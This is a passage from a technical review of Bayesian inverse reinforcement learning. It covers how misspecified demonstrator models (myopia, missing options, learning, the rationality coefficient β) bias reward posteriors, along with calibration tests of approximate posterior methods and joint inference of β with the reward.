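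In the gridworld, a rational demonstrator detours around the hole to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so his route shows which value it has.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car merges between two others and the observer must infer how much the driver cares about speed. With four candidate weights, a uniform belief has a log loss of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved alike under all four weights, and the observer's log loss was 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690. This experiment is weaker evidence than the exact calculations because it needed sampling and an invented noise model.

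Chan and colleagues also prove that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can be far more informative than a perfect one. Suppose one option is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth 0. A perfect demonstrator always picks the first, so his choices never show how much he values it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks it with a probability that is different for each possible value. However, the proof assumes that the observer knows this probability exactly. If she had to infer the value from observed choices at β = 1, she would need about 1,200 of them on average to favour a true value of 5 over 6 by 20 to 1, and she would also have to know β.

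### Options the demonstrator never considered

An observer can understand a demonstrator's reasoning and still misjudge which options he had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also saw the cheaper, larger pack infers that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

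Suppose he would actually prefer the cheap pack by 2. The robot assumes β = 1 and starts out thinking it equally likely that he prefers the cheap pack by 2 or the flashy one by 2. After he buys the flashy pack once, the robot puts the probability that he prefers it at 88%, and after three purchases at 99.8%. The correct probability stays at 50%, because he sees only the flashy pack and so buying it is no evidence that he prefers it.

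Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by how the observer's assumed set of options relates to the real one, and by whether the demonstrator had access to the best option in either set. They leave out cases in which the demonstrator picks something the observer thought impossible, since that would reveal the mistake.

They tested each class on 24 randomly generated pairs of option sets in four gridworlds with lava. The observer had to infer how much the demonstrator minded lava and how much he minded taking time. The demonstrator always chose his best available route.

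They measure confidence by entropy change, which is the entropy of the posterior under the correct option set minus its entropy under the assumed one. A positive value means the mistake made the observer too certain. They measure regret against the plan that the correct posterior would have produced, so regret can be negative if a mistake helps.

| Class | Options the observer assumes | Who has the best option | Tendency | Mean regret |
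|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Both | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and more | Both | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some real, some not | Both | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and more | Only the observer's set | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some real, some not | Only the observer's set | Unclear | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often left the plan as good as before. B3 was the worst class because the demonstrator's choice can be the worst of all the options the observer believes he had. In one example, he picks the less bad of two terrible routes, but the observer compares it only with shorter routes through less lava and concludes that he likes lava and long routes. The average regret for B3 depends heavily on rare large values, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half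 of it.

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, because swapping the two option sets turns a case of one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set and every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Designers who habitually assume that people can do anything violate the second condition, because their errors are all in the same direction.

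### A belief that is too wide and badly wrong

Another of their experiments used a more natural mistake. The demonstrator considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The observer also considered routes that end elsewhere, including one that avoids the lava. The demonstrator took a long route through lava, so the observer thought the demonstrator had rejected the lava-free one. The entropy change was −0.614, which counts as underconfidence, but the regret was 0.666, well above the average for most of the random classes.

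A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four candidate rewards:

| | True reward | Each of the other three | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior under the correct model | 70% | 10% | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Posterior under the wrong model | 1% | 33% | 1.14 | 4.61 |

The second posterior is more cautious in the sense that it has higher entropy, but it gives 99% probability to a set of candidates that does not contain the true reward. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, regardless of the truth, so a posterior can be confidently wrong even when its entropy is high or exceeds the correct posterior's. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the posterior with the true reward, which is available in a simulation but rarely outside one.

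Even the direction of the effect on entropy is in dispute. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove that an observer who overestimates the demonstrator's options becomes overconfident and one who underestimates them becomes cautious, the reverse of the tendencies for A2 and A1. In their example, someone with poor control of a robot arm cannot avoid spilling at least 75% of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes he could have kept the cup upright, it infers that he wants to spill. In the worst case, the robot becomes certain of the wrong reward if it assumes too many options, and learns nothing if it assumes too few.

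The proof assumes a demonstrator who never makes mistakes, so each candidate reward function is either consistent with the choice or ruled out. Extra options can then only eliminate candidates. If the model allows for noise, an extra option can make the observer less certain. Suppose a diner chooses soup over salad, and β is 1. One candidate values soup at 2 and salad at 0, and the other reverses these values, so the first has a posterior probability of 88%. Adding pie, which the first candidate values at 1.9 and the second at −5, lowers that probability to 80%, because a diner who likes pie almost as much as soup is less likely to choose soup.

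The two sets of results are therefore compatible, even though Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options and Jonnavittula and Losey suggest a small one. The case for a small set seems stronger when people have limited skill, as with the robot arm, because assuming abilities they lack means interpreting their limitations as evidence about what they want.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

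In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who do not yet know their environment. Each demonstrator starts with an estimated value of zero for every action and revises these estimates after each trajectory using Q-learning, which moves an estimate toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The demonstrator chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 to the current estimates, so the first trajectory is random.

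The environment was a five-by-five gridworld with 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. An observer watched 181 trajectories, assuming that the demonstrator was Boltzmann and stationary, meaning that its behaviour did not change. On average, her probability for the true reward barely exceeded 4%. The earliest trajectories misled her most, because she mistook the effects of the demonstrator's inexperience for its preferences. This supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them.

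An average of 4% could come from two very different posteriors. An observer who learned nothing would give the true reward 4% in every run and would be calibrated. An observer who was certain of the right answer in 6 of the 150 runs and certain of a wrong one in the other 144 would also average 4%, but would be severely overconfident. Giles and Chan do not report log loss for this test, so the average alone does not show which case is closer to what happened. The second is more likely, however, because the exact posterior usually narrows over 181 trajectories.

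A rough model of the demonstrator's learning was enough to improve the result. A parameter λ determined how much the demonstrator relied on the rewards he collected rather than on his own estimates. When the true value of λ was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% on average.

A learner can reveal differences between rewards that an experienced demonstrator cannot. Giles and Chan built four rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so a stationary demonstrator behaves identically under all of them. When the demonstrator was a learner with β = 5, the posterior converged on the true reward. Shaping doesn't affect the choices of someone who already knows what each action leads to, but a learner reacts to each reward as he receives it, so his behaviour changes differently under each of the four. The observer must know his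 learning rule and initial estimates to use this evidence. Otherwise, she may mistake an unusual starting belief for a preference.

### People with known rewards, and later work

Experimenters can partly avoid relying on invented biases by paying people according to a reward the experimenters choose. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 people who had played a gridworld game for two cents a point. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the player two points, giving eight possible rewards. Some participants simply played, while others knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would also earn what the learner scored.

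The mistake they studied, misjudging whether a person is trying to teach, can make an observer either too confident or too cautious. Suppose the observer sees someone walk on the pavement beside a lawn, and had thought it equally likely that walking on the grass was allowed or forbidden. A person who is just walking uses the grass half the time when it is allowed, so the correct probability that it is forbidden is 67%. A person who wants to teach the rule would always use the grass when it is allowed, so the correct probability is 100%. An observer who mistakes a walker for a teacher is therefore too confident that the grass is forbidden, and the reverse mistake makes the observer too cautious.

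In the experiment, assuming that people were teaching gave worse guesses about the reward when they were only playing, as expected. It also gave slightly worse guesses when they were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant, even though the teaching model predicted their moves better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer the reward less accurately. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the likelihood that another does, yet gives the true rewards a lower probability. The experiment scored only the observer's best guess, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the observer's beliefs were.

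Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran the closest later test of the work by Chan and colleagues in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated myopia, extremal bias and optimism in other gridworlds, with exact inference over 1,000 candidate rewards, and measured the regret of planning with the posterior mean. An observer who knew the true bias often had far lower regret than one who assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator, even if the latter first estimated the best-fitting β. For optimism, estimating β was no better than assuming β = 1. The harm from ignoring a bias therefore appears in regret as well as log loss, and does not depend on the choice of β = 10.

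Their results for extreme myopia also show that a close fit to behaviour does not guarantee that the true reward can be identified. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model could reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with every candidate reward they sampled.

A literature search found no direct replication of the experiments on option sets or learning demonstrators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes the findings on option sets without retesting them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) develops a method for inferring rewards from learners and reports success on simple motion-planning problems, but it estimates a single reward function rather than a posterior. In May 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* still cited the 2021 simulations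 for the claim that modelling irrationality can improve reward inference.

The exact calculations cover worlds with at most a few hundred states, and researchers chose most of the biases because they were easy to write as equations. Real people combine several biases, but Hong and colleagues did not compute a posterior from their ten players' games. None of the three main simulation studies reports coverage, although with 25 or 64 candidates it would be easy to count how often a 90% credible set contains the true reward. All three also include the true reward among the candidates, so a better demonstrator model can always correct the inference. It could not do so if the observer had left out something the demonstrator cares about.

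## Coverage tests of approximate reward posteriors

Exact posteriors are practical to compute in small gridworlds with a few dozen candidate rewards, but not when every state has its own unknown reward. The analyst then has to approximate, and a poor approximation can be overconfident even when the demonstrator model is right. Simulations can also expose this overconfidence.

### Ranking the true reward

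The standard test is simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior and treat it as the true one.
2. Simulate demonstrations for that reward with the assumed demonstrator model.
3. Give the demonstrations to the inference method and draw, say, 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the reward in one state, and count how many of the 99 samples lie below its true value. This count is the rank of the truth.
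5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, the true value is another draw from it, so every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. The ranks also give the coverage at every level. For example, the central 90% interval contains the true value when the rank is between 5 and 94.

The shape of an uneven histogram shows what is wrong. The table gives the share of true values in each fifth of the ranks when the posterior is normal.

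| Error in the posterior | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Standard deviation half the correct one | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | 59% |
| Standard deviation twice the correct one | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Centre one standard deviation too low | 3% | 7% | 12% | 21% | 56% | 74% |

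A U-shaped histogram means the posterior is too narrow, a peak in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means it is off-centre. Talts and colleagues warn that successive Markov chain samples tend to resemble each other, which also produces spikes at both ends. The analyst should therefore thin the samples before concluding that the posterior is too narrow.

The test requires many runs of the inference method, and *Bayesian Workflow* describes the computation involved as substantial. The test also averages over all the data sets that the prior makes plausible, so a method can pass and still fail on the analyst's own data set. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant that checks the inference conditional on the observed data.

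### Why the prior passes too

A method that returns the prior also produces a flat histogram, because the true reward is drawn from the prior too. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show that this weakness, which many statisticians had thought unavoidable, comes from ranking only functions of the parameters. They recommend also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood.

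Suppose the true reward is drawn from a standard normal prior and measured once, with normal error of standard deviation 1. The measurement is more likely under the true reward than under a random draw from the prior in 70% of cases, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior. If a method returns the prior as its posterior, the true reward's likelihood will therefore rank high too often among the likelihoods of the method's draws.

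Few studies of reward posteriors rank the likelihood, so a reader has to look at the log score or the width of the intervals as well as coverage. The log score is the average log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. A high log score isn't enough by itself, because methods with high scores can still be overconfident, as Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*. They aim for the highest score among posteriors with correct coverage.

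### Three methods on a hundred gridworlds

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared three methods that differ in how they treat the optimal action values $Q^*$. All three use the fact that rewards are easy to compute from action values:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

ValueWalk is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that proposes action values and derives the reward from them, instead of proposing a reward and solving a planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues introduced it in 2024. In their tests, it cut computing time per effective sample from 246 seconds to 0.77 seconds in a 144-state gridworld, and its samples did not differ significantly from the original algorithm's in a nine-state gridworld. The 2026 test therefore uses ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior.

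QVIRL is a variational method that fits a joint normal distribution to the action values, including their correlations, and derives a distribution over rewards from it. AVRIL, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), is an earlier variational method that learns a distribution for each reward but only a single estimate of the action values.

The test used 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. Each state's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which was also the prior. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each. The test gave all three methods β and each gridworld's dynamics.

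| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log score for the true rewards | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Average distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Share of action probability placed differently from ValueWalk | 0 | 21% | 25% |

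The standard error of each coverage figure is at most 0.6 percentage points, so AVRIL's shortfall is not chance.

Bajgar and colleagues don't report a score for the prior, but the prior is a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, which has an average log density of −2.52. The prior would also have 90% coverage, so by these two measures ValueWalk and QVIRL are only slightly better than no inference. The reason is the small number of demonstrations, which give little information about most rewards, rather than a fault in the methods. AVRIL scores far below the prior, so someone who wanted reliable probabilities for these rewards would do better to use the prior.

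An approximation can also have correct coverage without matching the true posterior. QVIRL's intervals for the action probabilities have nearly the stated coverage, even though its predicted actions differ from the reference almost as much as AVRIL's do.

### Why AVRIL's intervals are too narrow

AVRIL makes a single estimate of the action values, which implies a single value for each reward. A soft constraint with weight λ pulls the reward distribution toward that value. The true posterior would spread over many possible action values, and therefore over many rewards, but AVRIL omits this source of uncertainty.

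A simplified calculation for one reward shows what happens to the width. Let AVRIL's distribution have mean μ and standard deviation σ, let the prior have standard deviation $s$, and let $x$ be the reward implied by the action values. The part of the training loss that depends on σ is

$$-\ln\sigma+\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2}+\lambda\left(\ln\sigma+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first two terms keep the distribution close to the prior, and the bracket is the soft constraint. If μ equals $x$, the loss is smallest at a width of $\sigma=s\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, which shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1. The demonstrations influence $x$ but don't appear in the formula for σ, so the width depends on the tuning constant λ rather than on the evidence. If several actions constrain the same reward, each adds a bracket, and the width reaches zero at a smaller λ.

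Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity in a nine-state gridworld. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. For the larger test, they chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate gridworlds, an advantage that users without a reference posterior lack.

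AVRIL's intervals were too narrow, and its means were too close to the prior mean. Its errors were also uneven. If every interval had the right centre and 43% of the right width, coverage would be 52%, as observed, but the log score would be about −3.8. The actual score was −7.57, so some of the misses must have been much more extreme than in that case.

### Policies derived from the posteriors

From each posterior, Bajgar and colleagues computed a standard policy, which maximizes the expected return, and a cautious one, which maximizes the average return in the worst 10% of cases. They scored policies under the true reward, with random behaviour at 0 and the optimal policy at 100.

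| Policy | Score under the true reward | Expected score under ValueWalk's posterior | Worst 10% of cases under ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, standard | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, standard | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, standard | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
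| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution raised QVIRL's worst-case score by less than the standard error and lowered its true score by about four points. Bajgar and colleagues take its lower worst-case score as a sign that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than the mean. Interval coverage for single rewards would not reveal this. The paper also reports that caution lowered the mean return for all methods, but in its figures caution raised the mean return for AVRIL, whose standard policy did worse than random behaviour.

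ValueWalk's standard policy has an expected score of 112 but an actual score of 75, a gap that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If the prior were exactly right, a policy's expected return under the posterior would equal its true return on average. Part of the gap may come from the scale, which is different for each gridworld. Another likely cause is that the experiment made the tenth of states with the highest rewards terminal, so an agent could not stay there and keep collecting the reward. The prior doesn't include this rule, so it allows very high rewards in states where the agent can stay. The posterior can therefore have 89% coverage for single rewards and still give a large error in a policy's expected return.

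### Assuming the wrong β

In an appendix to the same paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with a wrong rationality coefficient, β. With 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, they tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, which ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the optimal action.

With few demonstrations, assuming a β below the true value gave the best results. With more data, the size of the mismatch mattered more, but slightly underestimating β still did better than overestimating it. One plausible reason is that a lower β makes each action weaker evidence, so the method reacts less to chance variation in a small sample.

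This is evidence about predicted actions, not calibration. A wrong β can just rescale the inferred rewards, so their intervals could miss almost every true value without changing this test's result.

### Bounds on policy loss

A user who wants to know whether a robot's policy is good enough needs an interval for its regret. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) call regret "policy loss" and compute an upper bound on it. They sample rewards from the posterior, calculate how much worse the policy does than the best policy under each sampled reward, and sort these losses. They set the bound slightly above the 95th percentile to allow for the limited number of samples. With 500 samples, the bound is the 483rd smallest loss instead of the 475th.

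The test used 200 random 9×9 gridworlds with eight types of terrain, and the true terrain weights were drawn uniformly, as the prior assumed. The demonstrator was optimal, and the observer assumed β = 100. The 95% bound held in 98% of cases for policies from another learning algorithm. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older theoretical bound always held, but would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

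The result depends somewhat on the policy. In an appendix, Brown and Niekum started from the optimal policy and changed its action in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, the bounds held less often as the policy got worse, except for the very conservative 99% bound. After nine demonstrations, they held in more than 95% of cases even for the worst policies.

Another experiment used a demonstrator who did not follow the Boltzmann-rational model the observer assumed. At each step he took an optimal action with probability 80% and a random one with probability 20%. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but this one made them as often as minor ones, so no value of β made the model correct. The 95% bounds were still highly accurate when the observer assumed a β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, they often underestimated the true loss.

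In a state with four actions, for example, suppose the demonstrator takes the one optimal action 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. Under the Boltzmann rule, this 17-to-1 ratio implies a difference in value of $\ln 17/\beta$, which is 0.28 at β = 10 but only 0.06 at β = 50. An observer who assumes β = 50 concludes that mistakes lose little value, and therefore that the robot's own policy cannot lose much.

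This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong model. Brown and Niekum removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, so a random action that occurred once counted as much as an optimal action that occurred many times. Their code therefore computes a somewhat different posterior from the standard one, and removing the repeats may have caused some of the failure at β = 50. They also leave to future work how a user should find the safe range of β for a new demonstrator.

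Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They express regret as a fraction of the gap between the optimal policy and a random one. In 5×5 gridworlds, the bounds exceeded the true regret in almost every case and came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. Again, the simulated demonstrator always acted optimally. They also report a user study in which robots reached the performance people asked for without perfect demonstrations, but this does not show that a 95% bound holds 95% of the time.

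### When the demonstrator follows another rule

Simulation-based calibration uses the same demonstrator model to generate and analyse the data, so a pass is evidence only that the posterior was computed correctly. As Modrák and colleagues note, the method cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind real data. The observer who assumes β = 5 for a demonstrator with β = 1 would pass if her sampler were accurate.

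Formal guarantees have the same limitation. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose demonstrations so that a policy's regret stays below a limit with high probability. They calculate this probability from the reward posterior and assume that β is known, as most work in the field does. If the demonstrator model is wrong, the policy can meet this criterion even when its actual regret is far above the limit.

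To test the demonstrator model, the experimenter changes only the step that simulates demonstrations, using a different rule such as a myopic planner. She still draws the reward from the prior, computes the posterior under the assumed model, and counts how often the intervals contain the true reward. Running the ordinary test first would rule out errors in the computation.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often reward intervals contain the true reward. Brown and Niekum come closest, with a one-sided bound on policy loss. QVIRL's test with a wrong β measured action probabilities, and Giles and Chan measured the posterior probability of the true reward.

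A small example shows what the test might find. Suppose the difference in reward between two options is drawn from a standard normal prior. The demonstrator picks at random one time in five and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but the observer assumes that he always follows it. Under a normal approximation, her 90% intervals contain the true difference about 70% of the time after 100 choices and 37% after 1,000. As with a wrong β, she cannot detect the error from his choices.

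The choice of which quantity to check for coverage matters in such a test. In the 8×8 gridworlds, most reward intervals are almost as wide as the prior's, so they would probably keep near-correct coverage even if the demonstrator model were badly wrong. Checking coverage for regret, or for a difference in value that the demonstrations identify well, would be a more demanding test.

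## Inferring the demonstrator's rationality together with the reward

An analyst who doesn't know how reliable a demonstrator is can infer β along with the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator seems to make many mistakes, the inferred β is low and each choice counts as weaker evidence about the reward. This helps when the only danger is assuming too high a β, but not when the mistakes all point the same way.

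### A posterior over two unknowns

Joint inference needs a prior for β as well as for the reward:

$$P(R,\beta\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R,\beta)\,P(R)\,P(\beta),\qquad P(R\mid D)=\int P(R,\beta\mid D)\,d\beta.$$

The reward posterior on the right averages over β, weighting each value by its posterior probability. It has correct average coverage if demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational and their β values follow $P(\beta)$.

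If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R=\theta^\top\phi$, the demonstrations still determine only the product βθ. Suppose the true β and the true difference in reward between two options are both 1, and the analyst has learned from unlimited choices that their product is 1. If she gives the logarithms of β and of the difference independent standard normal priors, her 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.31 to 3.2. This interval is wide but contains the true difference, unlike the narrow posterior around 0.2 that resulted from assuming β = 5.

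Many methods remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of θ, for example by requiring the squared weights to sum to 1. The direction of θ then describes what the demonstrator prefers, and β describes how closely the choices follow those preferences. But β now reflects both how carefully the demonstrator chooses and how strong their preferences are, so a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can get the same low β. An assistant that has to weigh the reward against an outside cost, such as a fee, would need to tell these two people apart.

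### Sixty choices out of a hundred

Suppose 100 travellers choose between two bus routes, and 60 take route A. The analyst considers two possible rewards, +1 and −1. Under +1, A is better by 1, and under −1, B is better by 1. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by $e^\beta$, and each choice of B divides them by $e^\beta$, so the final odds are $e^{20\beta}$.

With β fixed at 2, the odds are $e^{40}$, or about 240 quadrillion to 1. Travellers with β = 2 would pick the better route 88% of the time, so both rewards fit a 60–40 split badly, but the posterior only compares the two rewards with each other. The β that reproduces the split is ln(60/40) = 0.405, which lowers the odds to about 3,300 to 1.

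Those odds are right if the analyst knows from other evidence that β is 0.405. If she fitted β to these same choices, the odds are still too high, because she chose the value that fits best under +1 and then used it to evaluate −1. Under −1 the best-fitting β is 0, which means everyone picks at random. The observed choices are only 7.5 times as likely under +1 with β = 0.405 as they are under −1 with β = 0. The joint posterior allows for this. The last row of the table uses a prior under which the chance of picking the better route is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%.

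| Treatment of β | Odds for +1 after 60 of 100 choose A | After 600 of 1,000 choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | $e^{40}$ | $e^{400}$ |
| Set to 0.405 | 3,300 to 1 | about $10^{35}$ to 1 |
| Inferred jointly with the reward | 42 to 1 | about 9 billion to 1 |

Now suppose that B is the better route for these travellers, and 60% took A because a misleading map makes it look faster. In every row of the table, the posterior favours the wrong reward. Inferring β still leaves the true reward with a probability of 2.3% after 100 choices, but practically rules it out after 1,000. For any positive β, the Boltzmann model implies that the better option is also the more popular one, so it cannot represent a mistake that most people share. Tempering the likelihood would soften the odds in the same way, but the wrong reward would still be ahead.

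In Steinhardt and Evans's procrastination example, the standard model also infers the noise jointly with the reward, yet it still comes to assign high probability to Alice not caring about her task. When she does the task on the last day, its estimated value returns almost to the prior mean, because the model now attributes her whole sequence of actions to noise. This removes the overconfidence but also discards nearly all the information her behaviour could have given about her preferences.

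### One coefficient per person, or per kind of feedback

In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested joint inference on simulated people steering a mobile robot. The robot had to reach a goal across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The observer had to infer five preference weights and the person's expertise, which corresponds to β and had six possible levels from 0.1 to 100. The observer considered between 5 and 20 sets of weights and saw 20 drives in each of 300 cases.

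Observers who assumed a wrong fixed expertise had about 100 times the regret of those who inferred it. The comparison is harsh because the researchers always took the wrong value from a different expertise group, so it was off by a factor of at least five. Their measure also compares state values under the true and estimated rewards, so it can count a harmless change of scale as regret. After 20 drives, joint inference recognised the least skilled people as novices but could not tell a β of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

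The same person may be more reliable at some tasks than at others, so Ghosal and colleagues estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, where the person chooses when to halt the robot. To estimate β, they give the person a reward to pursue and find the value of β that makes the person's responses most likely. Knowing the reward in these tasks removes the ambiguity in the product of β and the reward, provided the unknown reward is on the same scale, which they ensure by giving all rewards the same length.

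In their simulations, the observer saw five responses for each of four known rewards, then five responses for the unknown one. When the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, calibrating β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1. Calibration also helped with some systematic biases. For a demonstrator who was both myopic and too focused on the most intense moment, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the calibrated β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. A regret of 1 is no better than random behaviour. The last two figures are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of about 0.1. Calibration failed for optimistic demonstrators partly because their best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value estimated on known rewards did not fit a new one.

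Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a high assumed β turns each mistake into strong evidence against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. One of their supporting arguments is wrong. They state that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β, but their proof leaves out the likelihood's denominator. The likelihood is higher for a reward that favours the chosen option more strongly than the true reward does. In their own results, when β was underestimated, regret stayed low but the error in the inferred weights rose, so an interval for those weights could be badly wrong even when the plan was good.

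A wrong β also affects which questions a robot asks. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable at both, and less informative when people were reliable at both. In one test, people were excellent at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly, and using the correct β values to choose them made a large difference.

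Ghosal and colleagues then ran a small study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. They estimated β for each reward from the feedback on the other four. Calibration reduced regret for demonstrations and helped most when the robot chose its own questions. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study supports calibration where experimenters can assign people a goal, though people may be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with their own.

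### One coefficient per demonstrator, or per feature

Demonstrators can also differ in the reward they pursue. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i$ and a reward error $\epsilon_i$. Their method, IRLEED, models demonstrator $i$ as pursuing $\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the shared true reward.

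The behaviour of demonstrator $i$ depends only on $u_i=\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, so any $\theta$ reproduces everyone's behaviour exactly if $\epsilon_i=u_i/\beta_i-\theta$. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but every other reward does too. They acknowledge that the maximum is not unique and that they cannot guarantee recovering the true reward.

Fitting the shared reward first, or penalising large $\epsilon_i$, selects an answer by favouring small errors. If all the β values are 1 and the penalty is on squared errors, the estimate of θ is the average of the demonstrators' apparent rewards. This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the errors with mean zero. Three demonstrators who act as if a feature were worth 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 give an estimate of 1.0. If they all overrate the feature by a further 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.5. Pooling demonstrators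 therefore averages out their individual errors but keeps any error they share, as in the example of the misleading map.

The gridworld tests satisfied this assumption by design, because the errors came from a normal distribution with mean zero. Across 121 combinations of noise and error, with five demonstrators providing 40 trajectories each, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning. In two Atari games, with data from both human players and a trained agent, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the method it extends. Both figures measure how well the policies performed, and Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check whether the inferred rewards were right outside the gridworlds.

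A person can also attend to some parts of a task and neglect others. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

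Fixing the length of $\theta$ no longer identifies the reward, because each feature has its own unknown product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the person may be indifferent to the laptop ($\theta_i$ near zero) or may not have been paying attention to it ($\beta_i$ near zero).

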